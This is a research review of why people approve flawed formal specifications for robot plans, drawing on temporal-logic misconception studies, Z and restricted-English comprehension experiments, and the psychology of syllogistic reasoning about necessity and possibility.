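By contrast, the people who wrongly approved invalid specifications often understood the rules well enough to draw winning plans within them, but did not find the losing plan. Satisficing should produce this pattern, but so would deciding on "valid" for some other reason and then drawing three plans because the software required them. The drawings do not rule out this second explanation because they do not show when a participant made the decision.

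Winning plans may be easier to draw within the rules. Most of a specification's rules are meant to steer the robot towards the goal, so a sensible route will often obey them by default. To draw a losing plan that the rules permit, a participant has to find a gap in the rules and use it without breaking any of them.

### The missing asymmetry

The main reason to suspect that people satisficed in 2023 was that they did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. But in the 2024 experiment, a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly.

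The experiment was large enough to give its null result some weight. After exclusions, 43 people gave about 430 answers. If roughly half the specifications were valid and the answers were independent, a difference of 13 percentage points would probably have shown up. The independence assumption is generous, though, and with ten specifications per person, one or two unusually hard ones could have hidden a real difference.

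If accuracy was similar on valid and invalid specifications, participants wrongly rejected about a third of the valid ones. Early stopping cannot explain those errors, because it leads only to wrong approvals.

The feedback group is hard to fit into this picture. To reject a specification, its members needed a losing plan that the specification permitted, and a valid specification permits none. If the software fully enforced this requirement, they could get a valid specification wrong only by giving up. They gave up on just eight questions, so nearly all their other errors must have been approvals of invalid specifications.

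Participants may also have leaned towards answering "valid", judging by the number of plans they drew. The software accepted 398 of their plans, and they answered 152 questions without giving up. If each "valid" answer came with exactly three accepted plans and each "invalid" answer with exactly one, they answered "valid" 123 times and "invalid" 29 times. The true split was probably less extreme, because some people may have saved a winning plan or two before finding a losing one. With two accepted plans for each "invalid" answer, the split would be 94 to 58.

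The software may have checked only whether plans obeyed the specification and not whether they won or lost, in which case people could still have rejected valid specifications. The feedback group may also have leaned towards "valid" while the no-feedback group, which could justify "invalid" with one unchecked drawing, leaned towards "invalid". A breakdown of accuracy by group and validity would help settle this, but Hurley and colleagues report neither that breakdown nor the raw data. Until someone reports them, the failure to reproduce the asymmetry is some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that early stopping is the main problem.

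### The five explanations again

Of the five explanations for the 2023 errors, misreading the rules has the most support. In the no-feedback group, a third of the plans broke specifications that participants had in front of them, with the operators written out as words. Seven participants said the way the specifications were presented or written confused them, and four of these mentioned nested statements. Only 32% of people judged the hardest specification correctly, while guessing would have given about 50%, so something about it must have misled them. It contained a "not", but other specifications with a "not" and similar complexity were not unusually hard, so the word alone cannot have been the cause.

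Misreading also accounts for only part of the problem. The feedback group scored only 67%, even though its members could not proceed with plans that broke the rules and so had a chance to notice when they had misread something. People can check that a plan obeys the rules without thinking about the plans they haven't drawn.

That does not rule out early stopping, which fits the wrong approvals that came with permitted plans. Early stopping also fits the finding that three winning plans did not improve accuracy much, but most other explanations fit that too. Approving by default would produce many of the same errors, and it is harder to distinguish from early stopping here than in 2023 because every specification permitted some plan.

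The experiment gives some reason to doubt that many people misread "always wins" as "can win". Under the instructions for both drawing groups, one losing plan was enough to answer "invalid", which would make little sense if the question were whether blue could win. These instructions should have helped anyone who would otherwise have misread the question, but neither drawing group scored significantly higher than the control group. This is weak evidence because the groups were small.

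Low effort played some part, since eight people gave up. The pay may have contributed, as it had in 2023. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would have earned $25 on average, only $3 less than someone with 65% accuracy. But the participants who remained in the drawing groups spent twice as long as the control group and did little better. If they made too little effort, it was in looking for losing plans, which the experiment did not require of anyone who wanted to approve.

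### A robot that wants to lose

After the experiment, 14 participants described some confusion or frustration, with comments ranging from "a little complicated" to "mind boggling". Eight of them had drawn plans without feedback, five were in the control group and only one had received feedback. The researchers think that having a plan accepted, or getting a hint when the software rejected one, may have made the work less frustrating. If so, automatic feedback might be worth having even if it doesn't improve people's accuracy.

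Across these comments and the think-aloud sessions, six participants explicitly mentioned both avoiding red and reaching the goal. One wrote, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If this participant found no way for the robot to get tagged, they considered whether it could reach the goal in under 30 steps.

The first half of this method is an excellent way to check a specification. It replaces a vague instruction to consider every plan with a search for a losing one, and the person checking doesn't have to assume that the robot will behave sensibly. This is the demonic reading of a specification, which this participant seems to have worked out without help.

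In the second half, at least as worded, the participant goes back to looking for a winning plan. But a robot that can reach the goal in time may also be free to wander until time runs out. To apply the same method to both ways of losing, the participant would have had to imagine a robot trying to be late. This may just be loose wording in a short comment, but the mistake is easy to make, because people imagine the worst more readily when they think about danger than when they think about delay. The researchers do not report how well this participant scored.

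### What the researchers proposed next

Hurley and colleagues describe good checking as a search for edge cases, meaning situations where the robot meets its requirements but violates the user's intent. They suggest training people to find such cases, or at least prompting them to look, and having software generate edge cases automatically. They also propose comparing laypeople and formal methods experts with people whose jobs involve finding edge cases, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

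They also recommend experiments that last longer than one session. Much of the research that found large benefits from active learning followed students for a semester or more, whereas these participants had less than an hour on average. Drawing plans might work better as training for checkers over several weeks than as a step in each check.

The group does not seem to have run any of these experiments since. Ho Chit Siu's dblp bibliography, last updated in February 2026, lists no later paper whose title suggests another test of people checking specifications. But Hurley and Siu worked on the 2025 survey that found so few tests of explainable AI on people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected to find such tests in 30 or 40% of papers.

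Suh and colleagues found that many of the papers that did include a test only asked participants whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. Neither test would have detected the problem found in the 2024 drawing experiment, where people could be confident and give the right answer but still have misunderstood the rules.

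## Do people trained in formal logic check better?

If people approve bad specifications because they misread the notation, people who know the notation should do much better. In the 2023 experiment, people familiar with formal methods did only slightly better and were highly confident, but there were just 13 of them. Other researchers have tested more trained people, mostly on an easier task than checking a whole specification. Comparing the two tasks helps to separate misreading from stopping early.

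### Four rounds of tests

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that counts steps instead of measuring time. They began the study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL.

In LTL, G and F mean "always" and "eventually", as in STL, but without time limits. X means "in the next step", and U means "until". The formula x U y requires y to happen at some point and x to hold at every step before that.

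In 2020, 90 students on a logic course at a US university wrote questions for one another and answered them. The exercise showed the research team what confuses learners, which is something experts are bad at guessing. In 2021, the team put the most revealing questions to 57 students and 29 researchers. In 2022, 11 students answered similar questions while reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given plan satisfied a formula. The plan was usually a sequence of settings for a red, a green and a blue light.

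In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on other groups, including people they reached through a research symposium on temporal logic and students new to the subject. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging one plan | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
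| 29 researchers, 2021 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 24 symposium contacts, 2023 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, after reading a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The first three figures for judging one plan count only mistakes attributable to a particular misconception, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Still, every group found judging one plan easiest and writing formulas hardest. Each formula had to express only a single sentence about three lights, yet even the researchers got more than a quarter of them wrong.

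### A formula that experts got wrong

One of the sentences that Greenman and colleagues used describes a red light that is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. One researcher's answer amounts to

F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red))),

or in words, "at some step red is on, and from the next step onwards it is never on again". Consider a plan in which red is off, on, off, on, and then off forever. F requires only that some step fits the description, and step 4 does, because red is on then and never again. The plan therefore satisfies the formula even though red came on twice. The formula says only that there is a last step at which red is on, which is also true of a light that flashes a thousand times and then stops.

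A correct version is

(¬Red) U (Red ∧ X(G(¬Red))).

Red must now stay off until some step when it is on, and it must never come on again after that step. Step 4 no longer qualifies because red was on at step 2, and step 2 doesn't qualify because red comes on again at step 4.

The faulty formula would be correct if F meant "the first time that red is on". Greenman and colleagues found this assumption in the answers of two formal methods researchers, twelve of the 2021 students and three of the 2022 students, and in a published robotics paper. As a specification, the formula is invalid in the way that worries Siu and colleagues, because it permits many flashes as well as the single flash the user wants.

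A writer could arrive at this formula in two ways. The writer may believe that F picks out the first occasion. Or the writer may know what F means but satisfice while writing, by picturing a light that flashes once, seeing that the formula allows this, and considering no other cases.

Another question helps to distinguish misunderstanding F from failing to think of other plans. Students had to say whether F(G(Red)), "eventually red is always on", is true of a plan in which red flickers before it stays on. It is true, but someone who thinks F refers to the first occasion will say no. At most three of the 57 students in 2021 made that mistake, compared with the twelve who made it when writing formulas. So most of the twelve probably understood F well enough when shown a plan like this, and went wrong because they didn't think of one themselves. The formulas were different and the numbers are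 small, but this is some of the better evidence that even people who can read the notation make errors because they don't consider other plans.

### One plan and all permitted plans

Let P again be the set of plans that satisfy a specification and W the set that fulfil the intent. Someone who judges one plan p has to decide whether p ∈ P, which they can do by working through p step by step. Someone who validates a specification has to decide whether P ⊆ W and whether P is non-empty, so they must consider plans that nobody has shown them.

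In the LTL surveys, a plan had four states and a fifth that repeated forever, all visible on the screen. A careless reader might ignore the last state or two, but the task did not involve searching through plans. Mistakes must therefore come from misreading the formula or the picture, or from a slip, rather than from stopping at one winning plan.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that people had more difficulty recognising a plan that breaks a formula (a mismatch) than one that satisfies it (a match). Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones for both matches and mismatches in every group, except for mismatches judged by the 2022 students. The 2021 students also had more trouble with mismatches than with matches. The researchers see a parallel with the affirmation bias in their own experiment.

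This weakens the case for satisficing, because the lean towards "yes" that suggested it in 2023 also appears in this task, which involves no search through plans. If people lean towards "yes" anyway, early stopping may have added to the 2023 lean but isn't needed to explain it.

But the reanalysis may not show a general lean towards "yes" either. The most common mistake in judging plans was to think that x U y is true even if y never happens. This was 29 of the 64 mistakes that Greenman and colleagues classified among the 2021 students and 9 of the 14 among the 2022 students. Someone who makes this mistake reads "Red until Blue" as a looser rule than it is, so they accept some plans that break the rule but never reject one that obeys it. Misunderstanding "until" could therefore have made mismatches look harder in general.

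Misreadings also have opposite effects on the two tasks. A person who reads a rule as looser than it is will think it permits extra plans. Some of those plans may lose, so the person will tend to call a valid specification invalid.

| | When judging one plan | When validating a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the rules to be looser than they are | Accepts plans that break them | Rejects valid specifications |
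| Takes the rules to be stricter than they are | Rejects plans that obey them | Approves specifications that permit failures |

The mistake about "until" therefore can't explain why people approved too many specifications in 2023. Only the opposite mistake, reading rules as stricter than they are, could explain that.

### Reading too much into the rules

People often make mistakes in this direction, particularly when they write formulas. The most common fault in the written formulas was a missing "always". For example, a participant asked to express "whenever the Red light is on, it is off in the next state" might write Red → X(¬Red). This constrains only the first step, so the light may do anything later. Someone who believes that the formula covers every step will approve it, because their reasoning is correct for the rule they think they are reading. Participants made mistakes in both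 directions when they translated formulas into English.

Some students also assumed that a light keeps its setting unless the formula changes it. LTL doesn't require this, so a light that the formula doesn't mention can turn on or off at any time.

Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, traces many of these mistakes to everyday English. "The door will open when you approach" may describe one occasion or every occasion, and listeners work out which from the context. "And" often means "and then". Gordon reexamined the wrong formulas from the later two groups and found that such habits could explain 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. Gordon classified only the answers, so a mistake that fits a linguistic habit may still have been a slip. If the explanation is right, it helps explain why English text did not raise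 scores in 2023, because people would apply the same habits when reading it.

A few mistakes look more like an incomplete search. The formula G(Red → (X(¬Red) ∧ X(X(Red)))) says that whenever red is on, it is off one step later and on again two steps later. Several participants translated this as "red blinks forever", but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and think participants might have avoided the mistake if they also had to give one plan that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. It would probably help more to ask for a plan that satisfies the formula but doesn't fit the translation.

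### Two views of Z

An older dispute concerns Z, a language that uses sets and logic to describe a system's possible states and the operations that change them. Psychologists already knew that people make systematic errors when reasoning about logical statements in ordinary language. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (*Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, 1996) set out to test whether people make the same errors when the statements are in formal notation.

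According to Siu and colleagues, this research found that computer scientists trained in Z sometimes used everyday heuristics instead of logic to reason about specifications. One was matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it involves the same things as the rule. Given the rule "if the door is open, the alarm is on", a person with this bias looks at cases with an open door and a sounding alarm, although only an open door with a silent alarm would break the rule. Participants also reasoned less formally when a specification referred to real things, as any robot's specification does. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly.

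Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, concluded that these findings "do not necessarily hold" and that modest training is enough to understand specifications. They tested 25 students near the end of a university course on Z. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about mathematical symbols, 79% of those about "if … then" statements and 63% of those about incomplete operations. They understood a simple "if … then" 83% of the time and did nearly as well on the equivalent "not A or B", but only 66% of the time when one such statement was inside another.

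The 63% is the most relevant figure for a checker. It comes from the part of the test where a specification permitted several outcomes, and the students did worst on that part. An operation in Z is incomplete if it leaves some part of the result open. If a Z operation does not mention a variable, the variable may take any value afterwards, whereas in an ordinary program it would stay the same. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs. Some LTL students made the same mistake about lights, and in both cases it makes the rules seem stricter than they are. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer advise people who write specifications to define the result of an operation for every situation, so that readers have no gaps to fill.

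Siu and colleagues object that the students were in the middle of a course on the subject and that they scored best at recognising symbols. Both points are fair, but the study still shows that people can learn to read a good deal of formal notation in about two months.

### Rules in restricted English

Some engineers avoid formulas by writing requirements in restricted English, where each sentence pattern has an exact formal meaning. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, on 17 of these patterns. For each pattern, participants looked at four diagrams of a system's behaviour and decided whether each one obeyed the pattern. As in the LTL task, they judged one behaviour at a time.

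The 26 people who had never used the language answered 75% of the 68 questions correctly, and the ten who had used it answered 79% correctly. The difference was not significant. Guessing would have given 50%. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous phrases, so people probably understand typical requirements better than these scores suggest.

Participants often made the same mistakes. One rule said that if R holds, "then S holds after at most 1 second". Formally, S may hold at the same moment as R, but only 47% of participants accepted a diagram in which it did. Another rule said that if R holds, S holds as well, and 36% thought that S without R broke the rule. Both mistakes make the rule stricter than it is. Participants did worst on the phrase "once R becomes satisfied" when R was already true at the start of the diagram. Between 11% and 17% answered these questions correctly,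 and those with training in logic did little better. Scores so far below chance mean that participants shared a reading of the phrase that differed from that of the language's designers.

Experience with formal logic otherwise predicted the score well, with a correlation of 0.65. In the 2023 experiment, where people had to judge whole specifications, the correlation between familiarity with formal methods and the score was only 0.28. The studies tested different people and measured experience differently, so the comparison is rough. But one would expect this gap if training in logic helps people read a rule more than it helps them think of all the plans the rule permits.

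### Teaching temporal logic

Results from two classes at a British university support the same conclusion. The students had attended lectures on temporal logic and done the 2021 test as homework before taking a new one. They misjudged only 2% to 3% of single plans but got 21% to 25% of their formulas wrong. Writing a formula takes skills that checking one does not, so failing to consider other plans can't explain the whole gap.

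The beginners in the first table made fewer mistakes after a lecture than before it, even though the second test was harder. But fewer students took the second test, and there was no comparison group that skipped the lecture. The students improved least at writing formulas, where the share of wrong answers fell from 66% to 63%.

The same research group has since built a free online tutor, which Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. The tutor alters a correct formula to match a known misconception, for example by deleting an "always". It offers the altered versions as wrong answers, so a learner's choice indicates what they misunderstand. A learner who picks one sees a plan that shows why it is wrong. After five wrong answers, the tutor also explains the learner's most likely misconception and sets more questions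 on it.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The two most common kinds of mistake were assuming an "always" that wasn't there and reading a formula as stronger than it is in some other way. Both lead a checker to approve too much. The tutor's designers chose which misconceptions to offer as wrong answers, so these counts don't measure how common each misconception is outside the tutor.

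The 2025 paper reports no test of whether the tutor reduces mistakes. In a 2026 talk, *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad and colleagues examined that question by relating a learner's chance of a correct answer to the number of questions already answered, adjusting for the learner and the difficulty of the formula. They had no comparison group, so this method cannot separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the courses in which many learners use it. The tutor also has learners choose a formula or judge given plans, and they could become very good at both without ever having to search a specification for a plan that fails.

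## Accepting conclusions that are possible but not necessary

Training in logic helps people read a rule, but a checker also has to think of plans that nobody has shown them. Psychologists have studied a similar problem using syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The conclusion follows only if it is true in every situation the premises allow, just as a specification is valid only if every permitted plan wins. Syllogisms use everyday words, and a reader usually has only a few kinds of situation to consider. If people still accept a conclusion after picturing just one situation, then difficult notation and huge numbers of plans cannot be the only reasons people approve bad specifications.

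### One argument, two situations

Consider this syllogism:

- All of the bakers are runners.
- Some of the runners are swimmers.
- Therefore, some of the bakers are swimmers.

The conclusion sounds reasonable, and it is easy to picture a group of people that fits it. But suppose there are only two people, Ann and Ben.

| | Ann | Ben | Are some of the bakers swimmers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | baker, runner, swimmer | runner | Yes |
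| Second situation | baker, runner | runner, swimmer | No |

Both premises are true in both situations, because the only baker runs and one of the runners swims. In the second situation, however, the runner who swims is Ben, who is not a baker. This situation is a counterexample to the conclusion, which is therefore possible but not necessary.

Psychologists call a person's representation of one such situation a mental model. Let M be the set of situations in which the premises are true and C the set in which the conclusion is true. The conclusion is necessary if M ⊆ C, possible if M ∩ C ≠ ∅ and impossible if M ∩ C = ∅. The condition for necessity has the same form as P ⊆ W, the main condition for a valid specification. Someone who pictures only the first situation and accepts the conclusion makes the same mistake as a checker who finds one winning plan and approves.

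Most syllogisms have a conclusion that is possible but not necessary. Each statement takes one of four forms ("all", "some", "no" and "some … not"), and the terms can appear in several orders, which makes 256 different syllogisms, ignoring the order of the premises. If every group mentioned has at least one member, the conclusion is necessary in 24 of them, impossible in another 24 and only possible in the remaining 208. The first two numbers match because a conclusion is impossible exactly when its negation is necessary.

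### "Must it follow?" and "can it follow?"

In *Reasoning about necessity and possibility*, Evans, Handley and colleagues (1999) asked people either whether a conclusion must be true given the premises or whether it could be true. They began with arguments that had only one premise, then tested all 256 syllogisms. The table shows how often people said yes.

| | Necessary conclusion | Merely possible conclusion | Impossible conclusion |
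|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether it must be true | 59% | 38% | 8% |
| Asked whether it can be true | 71% | 60% | 19% |

The correct figures in the top row would be 100%, 0% and 0%. People seldom accepted impossible conclusions, but they accepted more than a third of those that were possible but not necessary. For example, given that some A are not B, 70% of people thought it must be true that some B are A, although A and B may not overlap at all. In everyday speech, "some of the guests are not vegetarian" suggests that others are, so many people were probably making a sensible inference about what a speaker would mean.

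When the question changed from "must" to "can", acceptance of merely possible conclusions rose by 22 percentage points, but acceptance also rose by 12 points for necessary conclusions and 11 for impossible ones. Necessary conclusions have no counterexamples, so a better search for counterexamples can't explain why people asked about "must" rejected more of them. People were apparently more willing to say yes to "can" regardless of the logic. By a rough estimate, only about half of the 22 points could then reflect an understanding that "must" requires more than "can".

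The experiment on syllogisms had 120 participants in four groups of 30. Two groups judged whether conclusions were necessary and two judged whether they were possible. *Necessity, Possibility and Likelihood in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni, 2024) reanalyses the results for half of the premise pairs. Its averages work out at 38% of conclusions accepted as necessary and 58% accepted as possible. Only about 9% of these conclusions were necessary, so even if people had accepted all of those, three quarters of their "necessary" answers would have been wrong. About 91% were possible, so people also rejected at least a third of the possible conclusions.

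Evans and colleagues found that people accepted some merely possible conclusions as necessary about as often as they accepted valid conclusions, and rejected others about as often as they rejected impossible ones.

This is what one would expect if people built a single mental model and read the answer off it. They would always accept a necessary conclusion, because it is true in every model of the premises, and never accept an impossible one. They would accept a merely possible conclusion if it was true in the model they built first. If people built their first models at random, most merely possible conclusions would have intermediate acceptance rates, because some people would start with a model that supports the conclusion and others with one that refutes it. Rates close to those for necessary and impossible conclusions suggest that different people tend to start with the same model.

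If the same is true of plans, a second checker will help less than expected. Suppose each checker has an 80% chance of approving a bad specification. Both will approve it 64% of the time if their errors are independent, but close to 80% of the time if they err because everyone pictures the same sensible route first.

### Two theories of the missing counterexample

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who co-wrote the 1999 study, developed mental model theory, which describes reasoning in three stages. A person builds a model of the premises, draws a tentative conclusion from it, and then looks for another model of the same premises in which the conclusion is false. They drop the conclusion if they find such a model and accept it otherwise. On this theory, people accept bad arguments because they search incompletely and miss a counterexample.

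*Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) illustrates the theory with premises about beekeepers. If no beekeeper is an artist and no beekeeper is a chemist, some artists may be chemists, or none may be. No simple statement relating artists to chemists is true in all the models, so someone who considers enough of them will conclude that nothing follows. People are faster and more accurate when the premises have one model than when they have several, and Johnson-Laird and Ragni count this among the main evidence for the theory.

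Jonathan Evans, who led the 1999 study, later interpreted such results differently. In his hypothetical thinking theory, set out in the book *Hypothetical Thinking* (2007), people consider one mental model at a time, starting with whichever seems most relevant or plausible in the circumstances. They keep it if it is satisfactory and turn to another only if they find a good reason to give it up, which Evans calls the satisficing principle. He borrowed the term from Simon, whose house owner satisfices when choosing among offers, but applied it to deciding what to believe. Evans's use is much closer to what Siu and colleagues suspected of the people who checked their specifications.

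The theories disagree about whether people normally look for a second model after the first has given them an answer. The greater difficulty of problems with several models does not settle this, because people who only ever build one model would also make more mistakes on those problems. If Johnson-Laird is right, people who check specifications already look for losing plans and mainly need help searching more thoroughly. If Evans is right, many of them never start looking, and a tool that helps them keep track of alternatives will be of little use until something makes them doubt their first impression.

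### Why "not necessary" ought to be easier

Mental model theory also implies that some answers take less work than others, and Johnson-Laird and Bell (1997) worked out which ones in *A Model Theory of Modal Reasoning*. A conclusion is possible if it holds in at least one model and necessary if it holds in all of them, so the amount of work depends on whether the question is about possibility or necessity and whether the answer is yes or no.

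| Question | Work needed to establish "yes" | Work needed to establish "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be true? | Find one model in which it is true | Rule it out in every model |
| Must it be true? | Confirm it in every model | Find one model in which it is false |

People should therefore find it easier to infer that something is possible than that it is impossible, and easier to infer that it is not necessary than that it is necessary. The experiments in *A Model Theory of Modal Reasoning* confirmed both predictions.

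The second prediction implies that people checking a specification should find it easier to conclude "blue can lose" than "blue always wins", because one losing plan is enough to prove that blue can lose. In 2023, however, participants did well on valid specifications and badly on those that permitted a loss.

The 2023 scores conflict with Johnson-Laird and Bell's prediction less than they seem to. The prediction concerns the work of establishing an answer, but people can answer correctly without doing that work, for example by approving a valid specification after picturing one winning plan. The scores are what we would expect if many participants did this.

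Finding a counterexample can also be much harder than using one. A person can refute a syllogism like the one about the bakers with only two people, by swapping who swims. The losing plan on the 6 by 6 grid was one of 252, and a person had to notice the hazard in the corner or find the path to it by chance. One counterexample is enough in both cases, but the table above does not measure the effort of finding it.

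The 1999 figures for single premises fit the prediction about necessity, but only narrowly for merely possible conclusions, which matter most here. People correctly rejected 62% of merely possible conclusions and 92% of impossible ones, and correctly accepted 59% of necessary ones. The other prediction fits the same data poorly. When asked what could be true, people were right about 81% of impossible conclusions but only 60% of merely possible ones. This may be because of how people understand "some". If everyone in a group is a runner, it is logically true that some of them are, but many people take "some" to mean "some but not all" and will call the statement false.

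### Do people look for a second model?

Newstead, Handley and Buck (1999), in *Falsifying Mental Models*, tested directly whether people search for counterexamples. In the first of four experiments, they gave people syllogisms and asked which other conclusions they had considered. In the other three, they asked people to draw diagrams consistent with the premises, assuming the diagrams would reflect the models people had in mind. If people search for counterexamples, they should produce more models for syllogisms that have several than for those that have only one, and people who produce more models should make fewer mistakes. The researchers found neither pattern. They concluded that people may not routinely look for counterexamples in the way mental model theory requires.

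The method may miss some of the models people consider, because they may forget a model they quickly discarded or draw only the one they settled on. Still, all four experiments had results in the same direction. The second finding also resembles that of the 2024 experiment on specifications, in which people who had to draw several plans did not judge specifications significantly better than people who drew none.

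Serpell (2011) ran six experiments with a wider range of problems. Like Newstead's team, Serpell found that people did not search for counterexamples when they reasoned about syllogisms. But they did when they reasoned about conditional ("if … then") statements, and about spatial arrangements once they had better training in the task.

Alternatives may be easier to think of in these two kinds of problem. In a spatial problem, a person might learn that a cup and a spoon are both to the left of a plate, and have to say whether the cup must be to the left of the spoon. Anyone who pictures the objects in a row can swap the cup and the spoon and see that both premises are still true. In a conditional problem, the premises might be that an alarm sounds whenever a door is open, and that the alarm is sounding. Most people can remember something else that sets off an alarm, so they can see that the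 door might be closed. The syllogism about bakers doesn't offer readers a layout to rearrange or a familiar exception to remember.

Serpell's results are evidence that single-model thinking is not a fixed limit on what people can do. They are consistent with Evans's theory, which allows people to give up their first model when they have a reason to, but not with a theory that people never search for alternatives. They are also consistent with Johnson-Laird's view that searching for counterexamples is a normal human ability, provided that people use it less regularly than he supposed.

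Checking a robot's plan on a map is more like the problem about the cup and the spoon than the one about the bakers, because the checker can see the obstacles and imagine the robot moving around them. Better training could therefore plausibly get people to look for losing plans, even though most participants in the 2023 experiment answered badly after practice questions with feedback on every one. However, the spatial problems have far fewer possibilities to check. The cup and the spoon can be in only two orders, while a robot may have hundreds of possible routes. Time limits add another difficulty, because a map shows where a robot can go but not which rules still apply when it gets there.

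### When the conclusion is hard to believe

So far the conclusions have been about bakers or letters of the alphabet, so people have had no strong reason to believe or doubt them. People who check specifications usually have expectations, because they know what the system is for. They may have trouble believing that it would do something absurd.

In *Necessity, possibility and belief*, Evans, Handley and Harper (2001) ran three experiments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, again asking some people what must be true and others what could be true. People were markedly more likely to reject unbelievable conclusions than neutral ones, whatever the kind of syllogism and whichever question they were asked. They also accepted believable conclusions more often, and the effect of belief varied with the logical form of the argument.

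The conclusions people rejected when asked "could it be true?" matter most here. People had to judge only whether a conclusion was consistent with the premises, and a conclusion can be consistent with them but false in the real world. If checkers reason the same way, asking them whether a robot *could* fail won't necessarily make them take strange failures seriously. A checker shown a delivery robot that circles a fountain until its time runs out may object that no robot would do that, when the question is whether the rules prevent it. The analogy is imperfect, because participants judged a single sentence, while a checker has to imagine a situation. But it suggests that people are most likely to dismiss the least sensible losing plans.

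### How people answer when all the options are in front of them

Brand and colleagues collected new data on what people mean by "must" and "can". Each participant saw all 64 pairs of premises and, for each pair, ticked every conclusion that applied from a list of eight, or an option for none of them. One group of 100 people, from an earlier experiment, ticked the conclusions that were necessary. A second group, of 50, ticked those that were possible, and a third, of 49, ticked those that seemed likely.

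People distinguished between the first two questions. They ticked "none" 23% of the time when asked what was necessary and 13% of the time when asked what was possible. But no conclusion necessarily followed from 37 of the 64 pairs of premises, so the 23% should have been 58%, and people usually picked a conclusion for those pairs anyway.

When judging what was possible, people made the opposite mistake and ticked too few conclusions. On average, about seven of the eight conclusions were possible, but people ticked only about three. Of the conclusions they ticked, 98% were right, but they found only 36% of the possible ones. The researchers find this odd, since one example is enough to show that something is possible. Part of the explanation is again the word "some". Only 13 of the 50 people in this group agreed that "some" could also mean "all". Some people may also have stopped ticking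 once they had a few good answers, though the data cannot show this.

Logic doesn't determine which conclusions the "likely" group should have ticked. They ticked 2.3 on average, close to the 2.2 that others had called necessary and well below the 3.1 that others had called possible. Brand and colleagues argue that people often treat necessity and likelihood as nearly the same in everyday life, where a reasonable estimate is usually good enough. But the most popular combination of ticks was the same for "likely" and "possible" in 94% of the premise pairs, compared with 78% for "likely" and "necessary". So the evidence that people confuse "must" with "probably" is mixed. If they do, some of the people who approved bad specifications in 2023 may have meant that blue would very probably win.

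The new data are also a problem for mental model theory, or at least for mReasoner, its best-known computer implementation. Brand and colleagues fitted the program to each participant as closely as it allowed. Its predictions of what people would call necessary had an error of 0.21, where 0 is a perfect match. The answers of other people, who had been asked what was *possible*, predicted those judgments better, with an error of 0.15.

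Most of that failure seems to come from the program's assumption that anyone who accepts "all" will also accept "some", which most participants did not do. This is a fault in the program as an account of how people answer, but it has little to do with whether they search for counterexamples. The program did somewhat better on the 1999 data about possibility, where "some" seems to have caused less trouble, though it still missed much of the pattern.

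### Alternatives that people never picture

Newer versions of mental model theory also focus more on what people leave out of a model. Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe an inference that most people get wrong. People learn that either Jane is kneeling at the fireside and watching television, or else Mark is standing at the window and looking out at the garden. They then learn that Jane is kneeling at the fireside, and have to say whether it follows that she is watching television.

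Most people say yes. They picture two possibilities, one where Jane is kneeling and watching television and one where Mark is standing and looking out. Since Jane is kneeling, the first seems to be the right one. But the statement about Mark may be the true one, and then the statement about Jane is false. It can be false even though she is kneeling, if she is not watching television. People overlook this case because they picture each statement only as it would be if it were true.

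The same mistake could lead someone to approve a bad specification. Suppose a robot must either visit the charger and come home by the corridor, or wait at the dock and signal a technician. The robot may then visit the charger, come home through the workshop, and wait at the dock and signal, because that plan satisfies the second alternative. A user who wants to keep the robot out of the workshop might miss this and conclude that if it visits the charger, it will come home by the corridor. That kind of inference would be valid for a specification of the form "(A and B) or (not A and C)", like the one Siu and colleagues reprinted, because if A is true, the second alternative is false and B must be true.

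Johnson-Laird and Ragni also claim that people merge possibilities. People who are told that it may be sunny and that it may be hot infer that it may be both. This doesn't follow in standard logic, since the sunny days might all be cold. People don't merge possibilities that they can see are incompatible, such as the same coin toss landing heads and landing tails. Johnson-Laird and Ragni regard the habit as correct human reasoning and think the logic needs to change, but the habit is risky for someone checking a plan against a specification.

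In the capture-the-flag example, blue needed eight moves to reach the flag because it had to go around red's square. If the rules allowed only seven, no plan could satisfy them. A checker who took each rule separately would see that blue can reach the flag within seven moves by walking straight through red's square, and that blue can avoid red's square by going around it. If the checker then assumed that blue could do both at once, they would wrongly believe they had found a winning plan and could approve a specification that no plan satisfies.

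## What radiology found when it measured early stopping

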